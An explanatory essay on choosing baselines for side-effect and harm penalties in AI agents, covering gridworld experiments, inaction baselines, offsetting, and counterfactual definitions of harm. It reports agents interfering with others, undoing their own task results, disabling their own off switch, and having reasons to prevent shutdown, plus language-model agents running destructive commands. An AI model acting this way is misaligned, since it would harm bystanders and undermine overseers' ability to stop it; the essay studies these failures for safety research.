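# Normal functioning as a baseline for the side effects and harms of AI agents

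## What a baseline is for

When people say that an AI agent caused a side effect or harmed someone, they are comparing what happened with something else, called the baseline. Depending on the question, the baseline can be a state of the world, a policy the agent might have followed, or a level of well-being. In ordinary talk, people usually leave the baseline unstated. An engineer who wants an agent to avoid side effects has to specify it, and the obvious ways of doing so all have known faults.

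The standard example of a side effect is a robot that breaks a vase while crossing a room because the vase stands on the shortest path. Victoria Krakovna, a research scientist at DeepMind, used this example in a 2021 interview on the podcast AXRP to define a side effect as an impact on the environment that the agent did not need in order to reach its objective. The robot could have gone around the vase. *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2018) compares this robot with one that makes an omelette. The second robot also breaks something irreversibly, but an omelette requires broken eggs, so breaking them is part of the task and not a side effect.

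Most work on this problem uses the vocabulary of reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns by trial and error. A *state* is a description of the world at one moment, including where the robot stands and whether the vase is whole. An *action* is what the agent does at that moment, such as taking one step to the left. Researchers usually include an action for doing nothing, which has the same effect as switching the agent off for one step. A *policy* is the agent's rule for picking an action in each state. The *reward* is a number the agent receives after each action, and training adjusts the policy to collect as much reward as possible over time.

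If the reward depends only on how soon the robot reaches the far wall, breaking the vase does not lower it. The designer could subtract points for broken vases, but would then have to think of the lamp, the carpet and the cat as well. *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* (Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans, 2021) divides the reward into a part about the task and a part about how the agent should treat its surroundings whatever the task. Designers are more likely to get the second part wrong, because they have to foresee everything that could go badly outside the task. People have already arranged most environments to suit themselves, so a penalty on any large change can roughly substitute for that second part. This approach is called impact regularization, and most of the posts collected on LessWrong's *Impact Regularization* page date from 2018 to 2021.

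### The penalty and its three parts

One could simply forbid irreversible change. A rule that the agent must never make its starting state unreachable would save the vase, but it would rule out the omelette too, however much reward the omelette carried. Krakovna and colleagues therefore subtract a penalty instead of imposing a constraint. At each time step the agent receives:

total reward = task reward − β × d(actual state, baseline state)

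Here d is the *deviation measure*, the rule for measuring how much the two states differ, and β is a scale factor. Lindner and colleagues write the scale factor as λ and observe that most proposals in the literature fit this form.

The scale factor, β, sets the penalty, in task reward, for a given amount of impact. Suppose a household robot loses one point for every step it takes, and going round the vase takes two extra steps. Breaking the vase is a deviation of 1. Making an omelette earns 50 points and breaks three eggs, a deviation of 3. For simplicity, each penalty applies once. The robot spares the vase if β is greater than 2, and it still makes the omelette if β is below about 16.7 (50 divided by 3). Any value in between gives the behaviour the designer wanted. But if the detour takes twenty extra steps, the robot spares the vase only if β is greater than 20, so no single value of β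 gets both cases right. The formula contains no information about which breakages are part of a task. It relies on the intended ones earning enough reward to outweigh their penalty.

This problem also occurs in practice. Lindner and colleagues describe how designers often start with a high scale factor, at which the agent does nothing, and lower it until the agent does something useful. The range of good values can be very small, so a fixed step down may skip it and turn an agent that does nothing into one that is unsafe.

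The deviation measure determines how bad a departure from the baseline is. One simple measure is how hard it would be to get back to the baseline state. It reaches its maximum as soon as the agent does anything irreversible, so an agent that has broken one vase gets no further penalty for breaking a hundred. Krakovna and colleagues replaced it with relative reachability, which looks at every state the agent could have reached from the baseline and averages how much harder those states are to reach from the actual state, so that breaking a hundred vases gets a larger penalty than breaking one.

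Besides getting size wrong, a deviation measure can fail to distinguish harmful deviations from harmless ones. Lindner and colleagues imagine an AI system that runs a chemical plant and is penalized for the mass of waste it releases, whatever the waste is. The system has an incentive to choose the reaction that produces the least waste, even if that waste is mostly toxic and another reaction would produce a larger amount of harmless waste. Raising the penalty's scale factor would only shut the plant down.

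That leaves the baseline, which decides what the actual state is a departure *from*.

### Two jobs for one baseline

A baseline can filter out changes that the agent did not cause. On AXRP, Krakovna explained why a penalty needs a comparison with a world in which the agent does nothing, using the example of a person who eats a sandwich while the robot is crossing the room. Eating the sandwich irreversibly removes every option that involved it. An agent that loses reward whenever options disappear, whoever removed them, has an incentive to take the sandwich away before the person can eat it. With the comparison, the agent is not penalized for the eaten sandwich, because the person would have eaten it anyway. It is still penalized for breaking the vase, which would be whole without the robot.

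A designer can also use a baseline as a standard for how things ought to be, so that any departure from it is for the worse. A writer can easily slip from one use to the other. Lindner and colleagues describe the baseline as the state that results from a "default" or "safe" policy, then ask that it represent a policy under which the system harms neither its environment nor itself. Doing nothing is the default for both a cleaning robot and a system driving a car on a highway, but it is safe only for the robot, because the car would probably crash.

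In a comment on *Tradeoff between desirable properties for baseline choices in impact measures* (Vika, 2020), a reader, adamShimi, asked whether an impact measure should assign a value to the baseline, so that an agent would depart from a bad baseline and be penalized only for departing from a good one. In some of the post's examples the baseline was what should happen, but in others, such as one where a car kills a pedestrian, it was what should not. Krakovna, who posts on the forum LessWrong as Vika, replied that the baseline represents what happens by default, not what should happen, and is used to filter out effects the agent did not cause. To specify what should happen, people would usually have to supply information about each environment, which impact measures generally try to avoid.

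adamShimi was not quite satisfied: killing someone by doing nothing feels different from *not* killing someone by doing nothing. Krakovna answered that impact measures do not consider such judgements. Doing nothing is like never having entered the world at all, and if someone dies in the meantime, the death is no part of the agent's impact. Alex Turner, who also works on impact measures, put the difficulty with adamShimi's proposal in one line: "how do you know what should happen?"

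Krakovna's answer seems right as an account of attribution, but it fits the pedestrian example less well. In that example, the car is moving because the agent accelerated a moment earlier. From then on, the collision is what happens by default, yet nobody would say that the agent had no part in it. So even a purely factual baseline requires choosing when the comparison starts, and the inaction baselines differ mainly in that choice. A further problem, which Krakovna raised on AXRP, is that "doing nothing" is not well defined outside toy environments.

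A factual baseline also doesn't keep values out of the penalty as a whole. In the same comment thread, Stuart Armstrong, another researcher in the field, said that a pedestrian going from alive to dead is bad while a pigeon going from road to air is fine, so impact measures need to represent more of what things mean. Krakovna thought the deviation measure could handle this case, since hitting a pedestrian eliminates more options than startling a pigeon. But in the interview a year later, Krakovna agreed that an impact measure that is both useful and free of values is probably impossible. They discussed another of Armstrong's examples, in which a robot knocks a bucket of water into a swimming pool. Nobody minds if the water was ordinary, but somebody may mind a great deal if it was special in some way, and facts about buckets and pools don't determine which is the case. Krakovna would put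 the missing preferences into the way the agent represents states, or into the weights on the options it might lose, so that the baseline could stay factual.

Whether an outcome counts as harm also depends on what it is compared with. A surgical robot might save a patient's life but leave the patient with a limp. The patient is far better off than with no operation but worse off than with a sound leg, so a complaint about the limp makes sense. Some formal definitions of harm use a "default utility" as the comparison point and leave its value for the user to choose.

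### Why normality is tempting

Later in the thread, Turner suggested training a simpler policy as a baseline and comparing the agent with that instead of with inaction, which would help to encode "what should happen normally". Combining *should* with *normally* is appealing because, if there were a fact about what is normal, and if what is normal were also roughly acceptable, a single baseline could represent both what normally happens and what should happen.

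The word "normal" has both a statistical and a normative use, which Haslanger (2014) distinguishes in *The Normal, the Natural and the Good*. In the statistical sense, the normal is what is probable, while in the normative sense it is how things ought to be or how they are when circumstances are favourable. Bear and Knobe's experiments in *Normality* suggest that people often combine the two senses rather than switch between them. They divided 92 people into three groups and asked them about 20 quantities, such as hours of television a day. One group guessed the average, another gave the ideal, and the third gave the normal amount. For television, the mean answers were 4.00 hours for the average, 2.34 for the ideal and 3.03 for the normal. The normal amount fell between the average and the ideal for 70 per cent of the quantities, compared with the third expected by chance. There were exceptions.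 For example, people thought it normal for a doctor to run slightly later than the average doctor does. Bear and Knobe had also picked quantities for which they expected the average and the ideal to differ.

A further experiment makes it harder to attribute the effect to that selection. Bear and Knobe invented a hunting tool and showed people a hundred examples of different lengths, each with a grade for how well it hunted. They varied the average length and the ideal length independently. When people adjusted a picture to show a normal specimen, both the average and the ideal influenced the length they chose. People asked to show an average specimen were, if anything, pushed slightly away from the ideal. So the blend seems to come from people's idea of the normal rather than from a faulty memory for averages. A designer who asks people what normally happens in a kitchen or a hospital ward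 will therefore get answers with some evaluation mixed in, and won't know how much.

Medicine seems to have separated the statistical and evaluative parts of "normal". *The Average Isn't Normal*, by Cowles and Knobe, traces how nineteenth-century physicians used "the normal state" to mean the healthy one, while statisticians gradually gave "normal" a second meaning close to "average". The two meanings can conflict, since the average heart in a population under particular stresses may pump poorly. Patients still use the older meaning when they ask a doctor whether something is normal and hope to hear yes. Yet the doctor's answer appears to rest on physiology, not taste. The philosopher Christopher Boorse, whose theory ties health to statistically typical function, calls health in this theoretical sense a "value-free scientific notion" in an abstract on PhilArchive.

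The central dispute in the philosophy of medicine is whether he is entitled to the claim. *Naturalists* about health hold that biological facts alone settle what is healthy or pathological. *Normativists* hold that judgements of health and disease are, or include, value judgements. *Health and Disease* (Thorell, 2023) applies both views to Anna, a forty-year-old patient with a heart valve that does not close properly. A naturalist like Boorse would say her heart is diseased because it pumps less effectively than the hearts of most women her age. A normativist such as Rachel Cooper would say it is diseased because the condition is bad to have, Anna is unlucky to have it, and doctors could potentially treat it. Naturalists and normativists would agree about most patients, as they do about Anna, and Thorell also describes positions in between.

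Even if the naturalists are right, their account may not provide everything a baseline needs. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Concepts of Disease and Health*, naturalists often concede that judging whether a malfunction makes a person's life worse involves values. Facts about Anna's valve would then not be enough to show that its condition is bad for her.

The question is whether species-typical functioning, the working of an organism's parts at the level statistically typical of its species, sex and age group, can supply a better baseline for side effects and harms than doing nothing does. It and its rivals all face the same test, which has three parts:

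1. **Does the baseline attribute effects correctly?** The vase should count against the robot and the sandwich should not. Normal functioning starts at a disadvantage here, since a lung that works below the typical level shows that something is wrong with the lung and nothing about who damaged it.
2. **Does it create bad incentives?** Krakovna and colleagues trace two of these to the choice of baseline: interference, where the agent prevents changes it did not cause, and offsetting, where it undoes its own effects to get back to the baseline, even when those effects were the point of the task.
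3. **Does it need value judgements, and if so, where do they enter?** A yes is a cost, but it need not be fatal. Krakovna suggested on AXRP that an explicit low-impact term might be worth having even if people had to supply some of their preferences to define it, because they could then inspect that part of the reward separately. Values that come in unnoticed, under the word "normal", would not have that advantage.

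## The starting-state, inaction and stepwise inaction baselines

Most impact penalties compare the actual state of the world with one of three baselines. To define them exactly, write sₜ for the state after t steps, s₀ for the starting state, and I(s) for the state that comes one step after s if the agent does nothing. In a world without chance events, the baseline state bₜ is then:

| Baseline | Definition | In words |
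|---|---|---|
| Starting state | bₜ = s₀ | the world as the agent found it |
| Initial inaction | bₜ = Iᵗ(s₀) | the world after t steps in which the agent did nothing |
| Stepwise inaction | bₜ = I(sₜ₋₁) | the world if the agent had done nothing in place of its last action only |

Iᵗ means applying I t times. The starting-state and initial inaction baselines are the same if only the agent changes the world, because I(s) is then s. They differ once other people, machines or the weather also change it.

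Stuart Armstrong and Benjamin Levinstein proposed an early version of the initial inaction baseline in 2017, in which inaction means that nobody ever switches the agent on. Lindner and colleagues point out that this differs slightly from having an agent that is present but stays still, because its mere presence can affect the environment, as when a parked robot blocks a corridor. Later work has mostly used the agent that stays still because it is easier to simulate.

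### The sushi and vase worlds

In experiments from 2018 and 2019, Krakovna and colleagues compared the three baselines in gridworlds, small grids on which an agent moves one square at a time. The agents were very simple. They used tabular Q-learning, which keeps a table with an estimated value for every action in every state and corrects it from experience. Each agent trained for 10,000 episodes, and the published scores are averages over 20 random seeds. A score of 1 means the desired behaviour and 0 means the bad behaviour under test.

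The agents never saw this score, but the researchers used it to choose β, the penalty's scale factor. For each penalty, they tried eight values from 0.1 to 300 and kept the one that scored best. Designers working outside gridworlds have no such score for tuning β, so the successes probably make the method look slightly better than it is. The failures are more convincing, because a penalty that scored 0 did so even at the best of the eight values.

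The results depend partly on the deviation measure. Relative reachability starts from a number R(x, y) for how easily the agent can get from state x to state y. In a world without chance events this is γᴺ, where N is the smallest number of steps needed, and it is 0 if there is no route. The penalty is then:

d(sₜ, bₜ) = average over all states y of max(R(bₜ, y) − R(sₜ, y), 0)

If γ is 0.99, the "discounted" case, a state ten steps away has a reachability of about 0.90, so the agent receives a small penalty for making states slower to reach. If γ is 1, it receives a penalty only for making states permanently unreachable. Taking the maximum with 0 penalizes losses of reachability but not gains. Another variant penalizes both by using the absolute difference. Attainable utility, from Alex Turner's work, instead measures how much reward the agent could still collect if it pursued some other goal,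 and averages the absolute change over a set of such goals.

In the sushi world, a conveyor belt carries a dish towards a diner. The agent gets 50 points for reaching a goal square, and can get there equally fast whether or not it knocks the dish off the belt on the way. With the starting-state baseline, agents using relative reachability or attainable utility interfered by taking the diner's food away, and scored 0. They had the same incentive as in the sandwich example, because the agent is penalized for every state that becomes unreachable when the diner eats. With either inaction baseline, the diner eats the sushi in the comparison world too, and the agents scored close to 1. Agents with no penalty scored 0.8, which was better than agents with a penalty based on the starting state.

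Simple unreachability, which measures only how hard it is to return to the baseline state, did not cause interference even with the starting-state baseline. This was only because the agent cannot return to the starting state whatever it does, so the penalty stays at its maximum and doesn't affect the agent's behaviour.

The vase world also has a belt, this time carrying a vase that will break when it reaches the end. The agent earns 50 points for lifting the vase off, and the episode lasts 20 steps. With the initial inaction baseline, agents with discounted reachability penalties lifted the vase off, collected the points and put it back on the belt to break. This behavior, called offsetting, gave them a score of 0. In the comparison world, where the agent did nothing, the vase is broken, so the two worlds differ and the agent is penalized at every step while the real vase is whole. The agent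 has already collected its reward, so putting the vase back avoids the remaining penalty without losing any points. This holds for any β above zero, so tuning β can't remove the incentive.

With discounted relative reachability, counting losses only, the agents behaved as follows:

| Baseline | Sushi world | Vase world |
|---|---|---|
| Starting state | takes the food | leaves the vase safe |
| Initial inaction | leaves the food | puts the vase back to break |
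| Stepwise inaction | leaves the food | leaves the vase safe |

The stepwise baseline avoids offsetting because it updates the comparison world at each step to include what the agent has already done. One step after the agent lifts the vase off the belt, the vase is off the belt in the comparison world too. The agent receives a single penalty for lifting the vase, at the same step as the reward, and has no later penalty to avoid by putting it back.

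Some versions of the initial inaction baseline also passed the vase test. Undiscounted relative reachability that counts only losses produced no offsetting, because an agent with a whole vase can still break it later, so it has cut off no states and receives no penalty. When the measure also counted gains, the agents put the vase back even without discounting.

Krakovna and colleagues also tried a world in which the agent could disable its own off switch. With the initial inaction baseline, agents disabled the switch under the loss-only versions of relative reachability and attainable utility, but not under the versions that also count gains. Undiscounted unreachability passed both tests but failed a third, in which the agent should push a box to the side rather than into a corner. None of the measures they tried passed every test with the initial inaction baseline. The stepwise baseline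 came out of these experiments as the best choice, but they had no off-switch results of their own for it.

### Effects that arrive late

As defined so far, the stepwise baseline lets the agent destroy any number of vases without penalty if the damage is delayed. Suppose the agent puts a vase *on* the belt. One step later the vase is still whole, so there is no penalty. Two steps after that it breaks, but there is still no penalty, because by then it would have broken even if the agent had done nothing after putting it there.

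The usual remedy is an inaction rollout, a forecast of what will happen if the agent does nothing from now on. The forecast from the actual state is compared with the forecast from the baseline state. If the agent has just put the vase on the belt, the vase breaks in the first forecast and stays whole in the second, so the agent is penalized for the breakage immediately.

Turner's version compared the two forecasts at a single future step, which is easy to compute but misses anything that happens later. Krakovna and colleagues took a weighted sum over all future steps:

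rollout value of s = (1 − γ) × [V(s) + γV(I(s)) + γ²V(I(I(s))) + …]

Here V is the quantity the deviation measure uses, such as the reachability of some state, and the penalty compares the rollout values of the actual and baseline states. If γ is 0.99, a vase that will break two steps from now counts as γ², or about 0.98, of a vase that is already broken. Computing the rollouts requires a model that predicts what will happen if the agent does nothing. The researchers supplied a perfect model in the gridworlds.

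### The open door and the red light

Rollouts do not help when the task itself requires an action with a bad delayed effect. *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of an agent whose task is to go to the store. The agent must open the front door to leave the house, and if the door stays open, the wind will knock over a vase inside. The agent can prevent this by closing the door, which takes one extra step.

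Suppose the broken vase counts as a deviation of 1, β is 1, and nothing else counts. Under the stepwise baseline with rollouts, the agent receives a penalty of 1 when it opens the door, because the vase breaks in the forecast with the door open but not in the one with it shut. Once outside, if the agent goes to the store, the vase will break, but it would also break if the agent stood still, so there is no further penalty. If the agent closes the door, the vase survives, and there is again no further penalty. The total penalty is 1 in both cases, and closing the door takes longer.

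Under the initial inaction baseline, the comparison world is one in which the agent is still at home with the door shut and the vase whole. Counting the vase once, at the end of the trip, gives:

| Baseline | Door left open | Door closed |
|---|---|---|
| Stepwise inaction, with rollouts | 1 | 1 |
| Initial inaction | 1 | 0 |

So the agent will close the door under the initial inaction baseline, provided the extra step reduces its reward by less than 1. The stepwise figures assume that the measure counts only losses. If it also counts gains, closing the door adds to the penalty, because saving a vase that would have broken by default is another deviation of 1, for a total of 2.

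The same thing happens with the car that hits a pedestrian, who in the full example is crossing at a red light further along the road. The stepwise baseline with rollouts penalizes the agent for the pedestrian's death when it accelerates, before it has hit anyone, and braking later does not reduce that penalty. A careful driver who means to brake gets the same penalty for accelerating as a reckless one, so the penalty discourages driving but not running the light. The initial inaction baseline compares the outcome with one in which the car stayed parked and the pedestrian lived, so the agent has a reason to brake.

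Closing the door, braking at the light and putting the rescued vase back on the belt are all cases of offsetting, because in each the agent undoes an effect of its own earlier action. The stepwise baseline leaves out everything the agent did before its last action, which removes the incentive to smash the vase but also the incentive to close the door. A designer who wants agents to clean up their delayed effects therefore has to allow offsetting while stopping agents from undoing their tasks.

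Lindner and colleagues suggest that offsetting is desirable when it undoes something that was only a means to the task, like the open door, and undesirable when it undoes a consequence of completing the task, like the vase being whole. This seems right for these cases, but neither baseline contains the information needed to apply the distinction. An open door and a rescued vase are both just differences between two states of the world, and nothing in the two states identifies one of them as the goal of the task.

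### Repairs and what they cost

The designer can supply that information through the task reward. *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* proposes keeping the initial inaction baseline and rewarding the agent in every state in which the task stays done. The original vase world rewards it only once, on completion. For example, the agent could earn 1 point for each step on which the vase is intact, so it would lose all future points if it put the vase back. It is reasonable to expect a designer to specify what counts as completing the task, though not to list every possible side effect.

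Lindner and colleagues see several problems with rewarding an agent for staying in a completed state. A reward large enough to outweigh the penalty may also be large enough to make the agent seek such states and ignore the damage that comes with them. Many tasks have no moment of completion and instead give reward along the way. And an agent that earns reward for as long as it runs has a reason to prevent people from shutting it down. This last problem looks like the worst, because an agent rewarded only once, on completion, would lose much less by being shut down.

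A compromise is to reward the agent only once for the task and restart the inaction baseline from the current state whenever it receives a reward. When the agent lifts the vase off the belt and collects its points, the baseline restarts with the vase safe, so putting it back on the belt counts as damage. On the trip to the store, the agent gets its reward only on arrival. Until then the baseline still has the house door closed, so the agent has a reason to close the door behind it. But this relies on the reward arriving exactly when the task is done, and designers often add small rewards for intermediate steps to speed up learning. If the agent got a few points for opening the door, the baseline would restart with the door open, and closing it would again do nothing to reduce the agent's penalty.

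Lindner and colleagues sketch another approach, which uses causal graphs (diagrams of what causes what). Under this baseline, the agent could not undo anything the graph shows as an effect of the goal state, but could undo everything else. Someone has to supply the graph, and the task must have a definite goal. The rule would presumably also protect unwelcome effects of reaching the goal, the ones a designer would most like the agent to undo.

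The 2020 paper by Krakovna and colleagues mainly proposes replacing the penalty with a reward for keeping future tasks possible. While working on its current task, the agent imagines a randomly drawn future task of reaching a particular state. If it could reach that state in n steps, it receives credit proportional to γⁿ. If the agent breaks a vase, it loses the credit for every future task that needs the vase.

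On its own, a reward for keeping future tasks possible brings back the incentive to interfere. The paper's smallest example has two states, A and B. By default the world moves from A to B and can never return, but the agent can prevent the change. With a discount factor γ of 0.99, an agent with nothing else to do will prevent it unless future tasks set in B are at least a hundred times as likely as those set in A.

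A baseline policy removes this incentive. The designer chooses a default course of action, such as doing nothing, and runs it from the start of the episode in a simulated copy of the world. Suppose the real agent could reach the future goal in n steps and a reference agent starting from the simulated copy could reach it in n′ steps. The real agent then receives credit of γ^max(n, n′), which depends only on the larger number. If it could get there in 3 steps and the reference agent needs 5, it receives γ⁵ and gains nothing from being quicker. If the diner has already eaten the sushi in the simulated copy, n′ is infinite and the agent gets no credit for any sushi-related task whatever it does, so it has no reason to take the dish. Since max(n, n′) is never smaller than n′, no policy earns more of this credit than the baseline policy does. This proves that the scheme creates no interference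 incentive in a world without chance events, where its incentives are the same as those of relative reachability.

In the gridworld tests, an exact version with the baseline policy produced no interference and no side effects in any of the four worlds where it could run. Without the baseline policy, the agent took the sushi in every episode. Any larger application would need a neural-network approximation, which was less reliable. It interfered 0.05 times per episode when it used the baseline policy and 0.64 times when it didn't. In the largest world, where the agent collects three coins scattered among three boxes, the exact version ran out of memory. The approximation still caused 1.04 side effects per episode there, compared with 3 for an agent with no auxiliary reward. The tests did not include the door example, so the case for running the baseline from the start rests on reasoning through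 that example, which is simple enough that the lack of a test may not matter much.

These baselines are also harder to apply when chance affects the outcome. An appendix to *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* describes an agent whose default is to stand still in a room. One time in ten, a person walks in and knocks over a vase. The agent should not interfere on those occasions, and should not break the vase itself on the others. It therefore needs to know what would have happened on this particular occasion, not just the average over all occasions. In a simulator, one can rerun the episode with the same random seed, but it is unclear how anyone would do the same in a real room.

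### Moving cars and chaotic surroundings

All of these repairs still usually compare the agent's actions with doing nothing, and doing nothing is unsafe for the car on the highway. This affects the stepwise baseline most, because at each step its comparison starts from a car already in motion. The initial inaction baseline has the same problem if the agent takes over from a human driver mid-journey.

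An unsafe baseline also makes it harder to attribute effects to the agent correctly. Krakovna and colleagues describe a car on a winding road, where doing nothing at any point leads to a crash. If the agent spills coffee inside the car, it receives no penalty, because the coffee would have spilled in the crash anyway. A measure that counts gains would even penalize the agent for staying on the road. A driver who follows the road would be a better comparison, but it is hard to define such a policy without reference to the particular task. An expert could write a safe policy by hand, but this takes time and is not always feasible. Another possible baseline is what other drivers expect of a car. Lindner and colleagues think this problem must be solved before impact penalties can be used for tasks that need continuous control.

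Rollouts have a version of the same problem because they assume that the agent does nothing after its current action. An agent that is about to jump is therefore penalized as if it would never land properly. Lindner and colleagues suggest forecasting with the agent's own policy instead. In the door example, an agent that was going to close the door would then not be penalized for opening it. This helps an agent that commits to a whole plan in advance, but if an agent decides again at each step, closing the door would still not reduce its penalty once it was outside.

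In chaotic surroundings, small disturbances grow quickly, so a world in which the agent moved across a room eventually differs in countless details, including the weather, from one in which it stood still. Every action then looks like a large impact, and the agent either does nothing or, if the designer lowers β far enough, acts with hardly any restraint. Lindner and colleagues note that this matters most when the surroundings are sensitive to typical actions, such as moving about, that the agent needs for nearly every task. If they are sensitive only to something like firing a weapon, a strong penalty does little harm to the agent's usefulness. The better an agent is at predicting consequences, the more of these differences it will detect, and making it worse at prediction would hardly make it safer.

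Armstrong and Levinstein recommended describing the world coarsely enough to leave out the movements of individual air molecules. But any reasonable description would still include some differences, such as the difference between rain and sunshine. They also suggested comparing how likely each state is given what the agent did with how likely it is given the baseline, instead of comparing particular histories. Disturbances unrelated to the agent would then average out. In 2021, Lindner and colleagues knew of no penalty that implemented this.

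Comparing probabilities would also conflict with the requirement from the vase and the visitor. Suppose the agent always stopped the person from knocking over the vase, but broke the vase itself on one in nine of the other occasions. The probability of a broken vase would still be one in ten, as in the baseline, so the comparison would show no impact. Averaging deals with chaos, but it discards the information about particular occasions that is needed for attribution.

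### Impact penalties since 2025

Researchers still use these baselines, mainly in small reinforcement-learning environments. *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination* (2025) adopts the stepwise inaction baseline because the agent is then penalized only once for each action and never for not acting. These are real advantages, but neither helps with the open door. *Learning to Undo* (2025) doesn't use a comparison world and instead subtracts a penalty based on how irreversible each action appears to be, again for an agent that keeps its values in a table. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (November 2026) still summarized the side-effects literature as penalizing deviations from a baseline, often one in which the agent takes no action.

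Attainable utility is also used as a component of larger designs. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (Nayebi, 2025) ranks five objectives for an AI assistant, with deference to humans first, a low-impact term fourth and the ordinary task last. The low-impact term compares the assistant's beliefs after an action with its beliefs after a symbolic "inaction" that leaves the world as it is. This works in Nayebi's one-round game. If the world changes by itself, however, using the frozen present as the baseline would seem to bring back the starting-state problem on a smaller scale, because the term would penalize the agent for whatever other people did in the meantime.

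Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, apply a similar penalty to language-model agents. They compare each proposed action with a default, such as doing nothing or deferring to someone else, and automatically adjust the scale factor as the agent makes mistakes. This addresses the problem of choosing β. But their guarantee works by pushing the agent back to the default when losses accumulate, so it depends on the default being harmless, and doing nothing is not harmless when the agent is driving on a highway.

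Researchers have approached the side effects of most language-model agents in other ways. *Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026) observes that people have mostly considered side effects when evaluating these agents, not when training them. One exception is *RLVP* (Li and Shi, 2026), which penalizes agents during training for particular bad actions that a program can check, such as running a destructive command or calling a customer outside business hours. The program uses only the action and the state just before it, so it needs no comparison world or forecast.

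In tests with a small language model on TerminalBench, a set of shell-command tasks, this penalty cut violations from 3.71 to 0.66 per episode. The agents took about three times as many productive actions as agents trained on the outcome alone, so the drop did not come from doing less. Success rates were only about 10 and 12 per cent for the two groups, so the result is mainly evidence about harm. On simpler system-administration and customer-service tasks, success stayed high while violations fell to almost none. When Li and Shi trained agents on the penalty alone, success fell to zero in every run. They call this the "inaction trap", and designers of impact penalties see the same behaviour when they set β too high.

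This approach requires somebody to write the list of bad actions, which impact penalties were supposed to make unnecessary. *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* (2026) gives a reason to doubt that such lists can be complete. Agents that operate a computer sometimes do things nobody asked for, such as adding items to a shopping cart or enrolling the user in services, and people who write a scoring guide before the task often cannot anticipate these mistakes. The paper recommends waiting until the agent has finished and then separately checking everything it did.

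Recent benchmarks do such checks in different ways. *VeriHarm-Bench* (2026) gives each coding task an executable test for a specific harm alongside the usual test for success, and counts how often an agent both completes the task and causes the harm. Among the related benchmarks it lists, ClashBench measures whether agents complete a request by disrupting a task that was already running, and OverEager-Bench audits their tool calls for actions outside the scope of a harmless request. Judging scope requires knowing what the request covered, which a comparison with inaction cannot establish, because everything the user asked for also departs from inaction.

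## Definitions of harm and the default they leave open

Harm is narrower than impact because it is always harm to someone. Judging it means comparing levels of well-being. Philosophers have proposed several such comparisons, and in 2022 two groups of researchers turned them into formulas that an AI system could in principle use.

The simplest baseline for harm is how the person was before the act, which is the starting-state baseline applied to a person. Immerman, in *Harm, baselines, and the worse than nothing account*, shows why it fails, using a doctor whose treatment slows a patient's steadily worsening disease. The treatment helps, but the patient is still worse off afterwards than before, so under this baseline the disease's damage would count as harm done by the doctor.

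### Better off without it

Under the counterfactual comparative account, an act harms someone if and only if that person would have been better off without it. The patient would have been worse off without the treatment, so the treatment did no harm. Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022), in *Counterfactual harm*, call this the most widely accepted definition. Some philosophers instead count certain states, such as pain or disease, as harms in themselves.

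The account concerns harm overall, not harm in one respect. Eggleston (2025), in *Some Acts Really Harm*, describes a parent who uses moderate force to make a child accept a vaccination. The force harms the child in one respect, but if the vaccination is advisable, the parent has probably not harmed the child overall.

In 2012 the philosopher Ben Bradley identified two problems for the account as very serious. Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022), in *A Causal Analysis of Harm*, illustrate both with Batman. In the first case, Batman drops dead of a heart attack, and a millisecond later a flaming cannonball hits his body. Without the heart attack, the cannonball would have killed him, so he would have been no better off. The account therefore implies that the heart attack did not harm him. Philosophers call this *preemption* because one cause acts before another that would have had the same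 effect. The spilled coffee in the car on the winding road has the same structure.

In the second case, Batman considers giving Robin a set of golf clubs but keeps them. Robin would have been better off with them, so the account implies that Batman harmed him. Most people would say that Batman merely failed to benefit him. Bradley concluded that the concept of harm is a jumble and that philosophers should replace it with more coherent ones, whereas the two causal definitions are attempts to keep it.

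### Harm as a shortfall from a default action

Richens and colleagues keep the counterfactual comparison but don't always compare with the agent doing nothing. Whoever asks about harm names a *default action*, such as giving a placebo or following the standard clinical guideline. The harm is then the amount by which the person would, on average, have been better off under the default. Leaving out background conditions, and assuming that well-being depends only on the outcome:

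harm = sum over all y* of P(y* | a, y) × max(0, U(y*) − U(y))

Here a is what the agent did, y is what happened, and U is the person's utility, a number for how good an outcome is for them. The sum covers every outcome y* that might have followed the default action, weighted by its probability given a and y. Taking the maximum with 0 leaves out the cases where the default would have been worse, so they don't cancel the cases where it would have been better. A separate sum for benefit counts the omitted cases.

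Their main example is a disease that kills half of untreated patients. Treatment 1 cures 60 per cent of patients and has no effect on the other 40 per cent, half of whom die. Treatment 2 cures 80 per cent and kills 20 per cent. With either treatment, 80 in 100 patients survive, so an agent that looks only at survival rates has no reason to prefer one over the other. Richens and colleagues report that doctors systematically prefer treatment 1.

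To work out the harm, one has to know which patients would have lived anyway. Richens and colleagues suppose that three unrelated traits settle each patient's fate. Half the patients are robust and would recover untreated, 40 per cent are resistant to treatment 1, and 20 per cent are fatally allergic to treatment 2. A patient dies after treatment 1 only if they are both resistant and not robust, and such a patient would also have died untreated. A patient dies after treatment 2 if they are allergic, and half of the allergic patients are robust. If leaving the patient untreated is the default action, the results for every 100 patients are:

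| | Recover | Die, but would have lived untreated | Live, but would have died untreated |
|---|---|---|---|
| No treatment | 50 | 0 | 0 |
| Treatment 1 | 80 | 0 | 30 |
| Treatment 2 | 80 | 10 | 40 |

Treatment 1 harms nobody, while treatment 2 harms 10 patients in 100. For both treatments, the benefit minus the harm is 30, the gain in survivors over no treatment. Richens and colleagues prove that, in general, an action's expected benefit minus its expected harm equals its expected utility minus that of the default. An agent that maximizes expected utility is therefore indifferent to 10 extra deaths if they come with 10 extra rescues.

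A harm-averse agent maximizes a different quantity:

score = utility − λ × harm

If survival counts as 1 and death as 0, treatment 1 scores 0.8 and treatment 2 scores 0.8 − 0.1λ, so any λ above zero makes the agent prefer treatment 1. Leaving the patient untreated scores 0.5. If only treatment 2 is available, the agent will use it when λ is below 3. Above 3, it will leave its patients untreated and let half of them die rather than risk killing any. Setting β too high in an impact penalty has the same effect.

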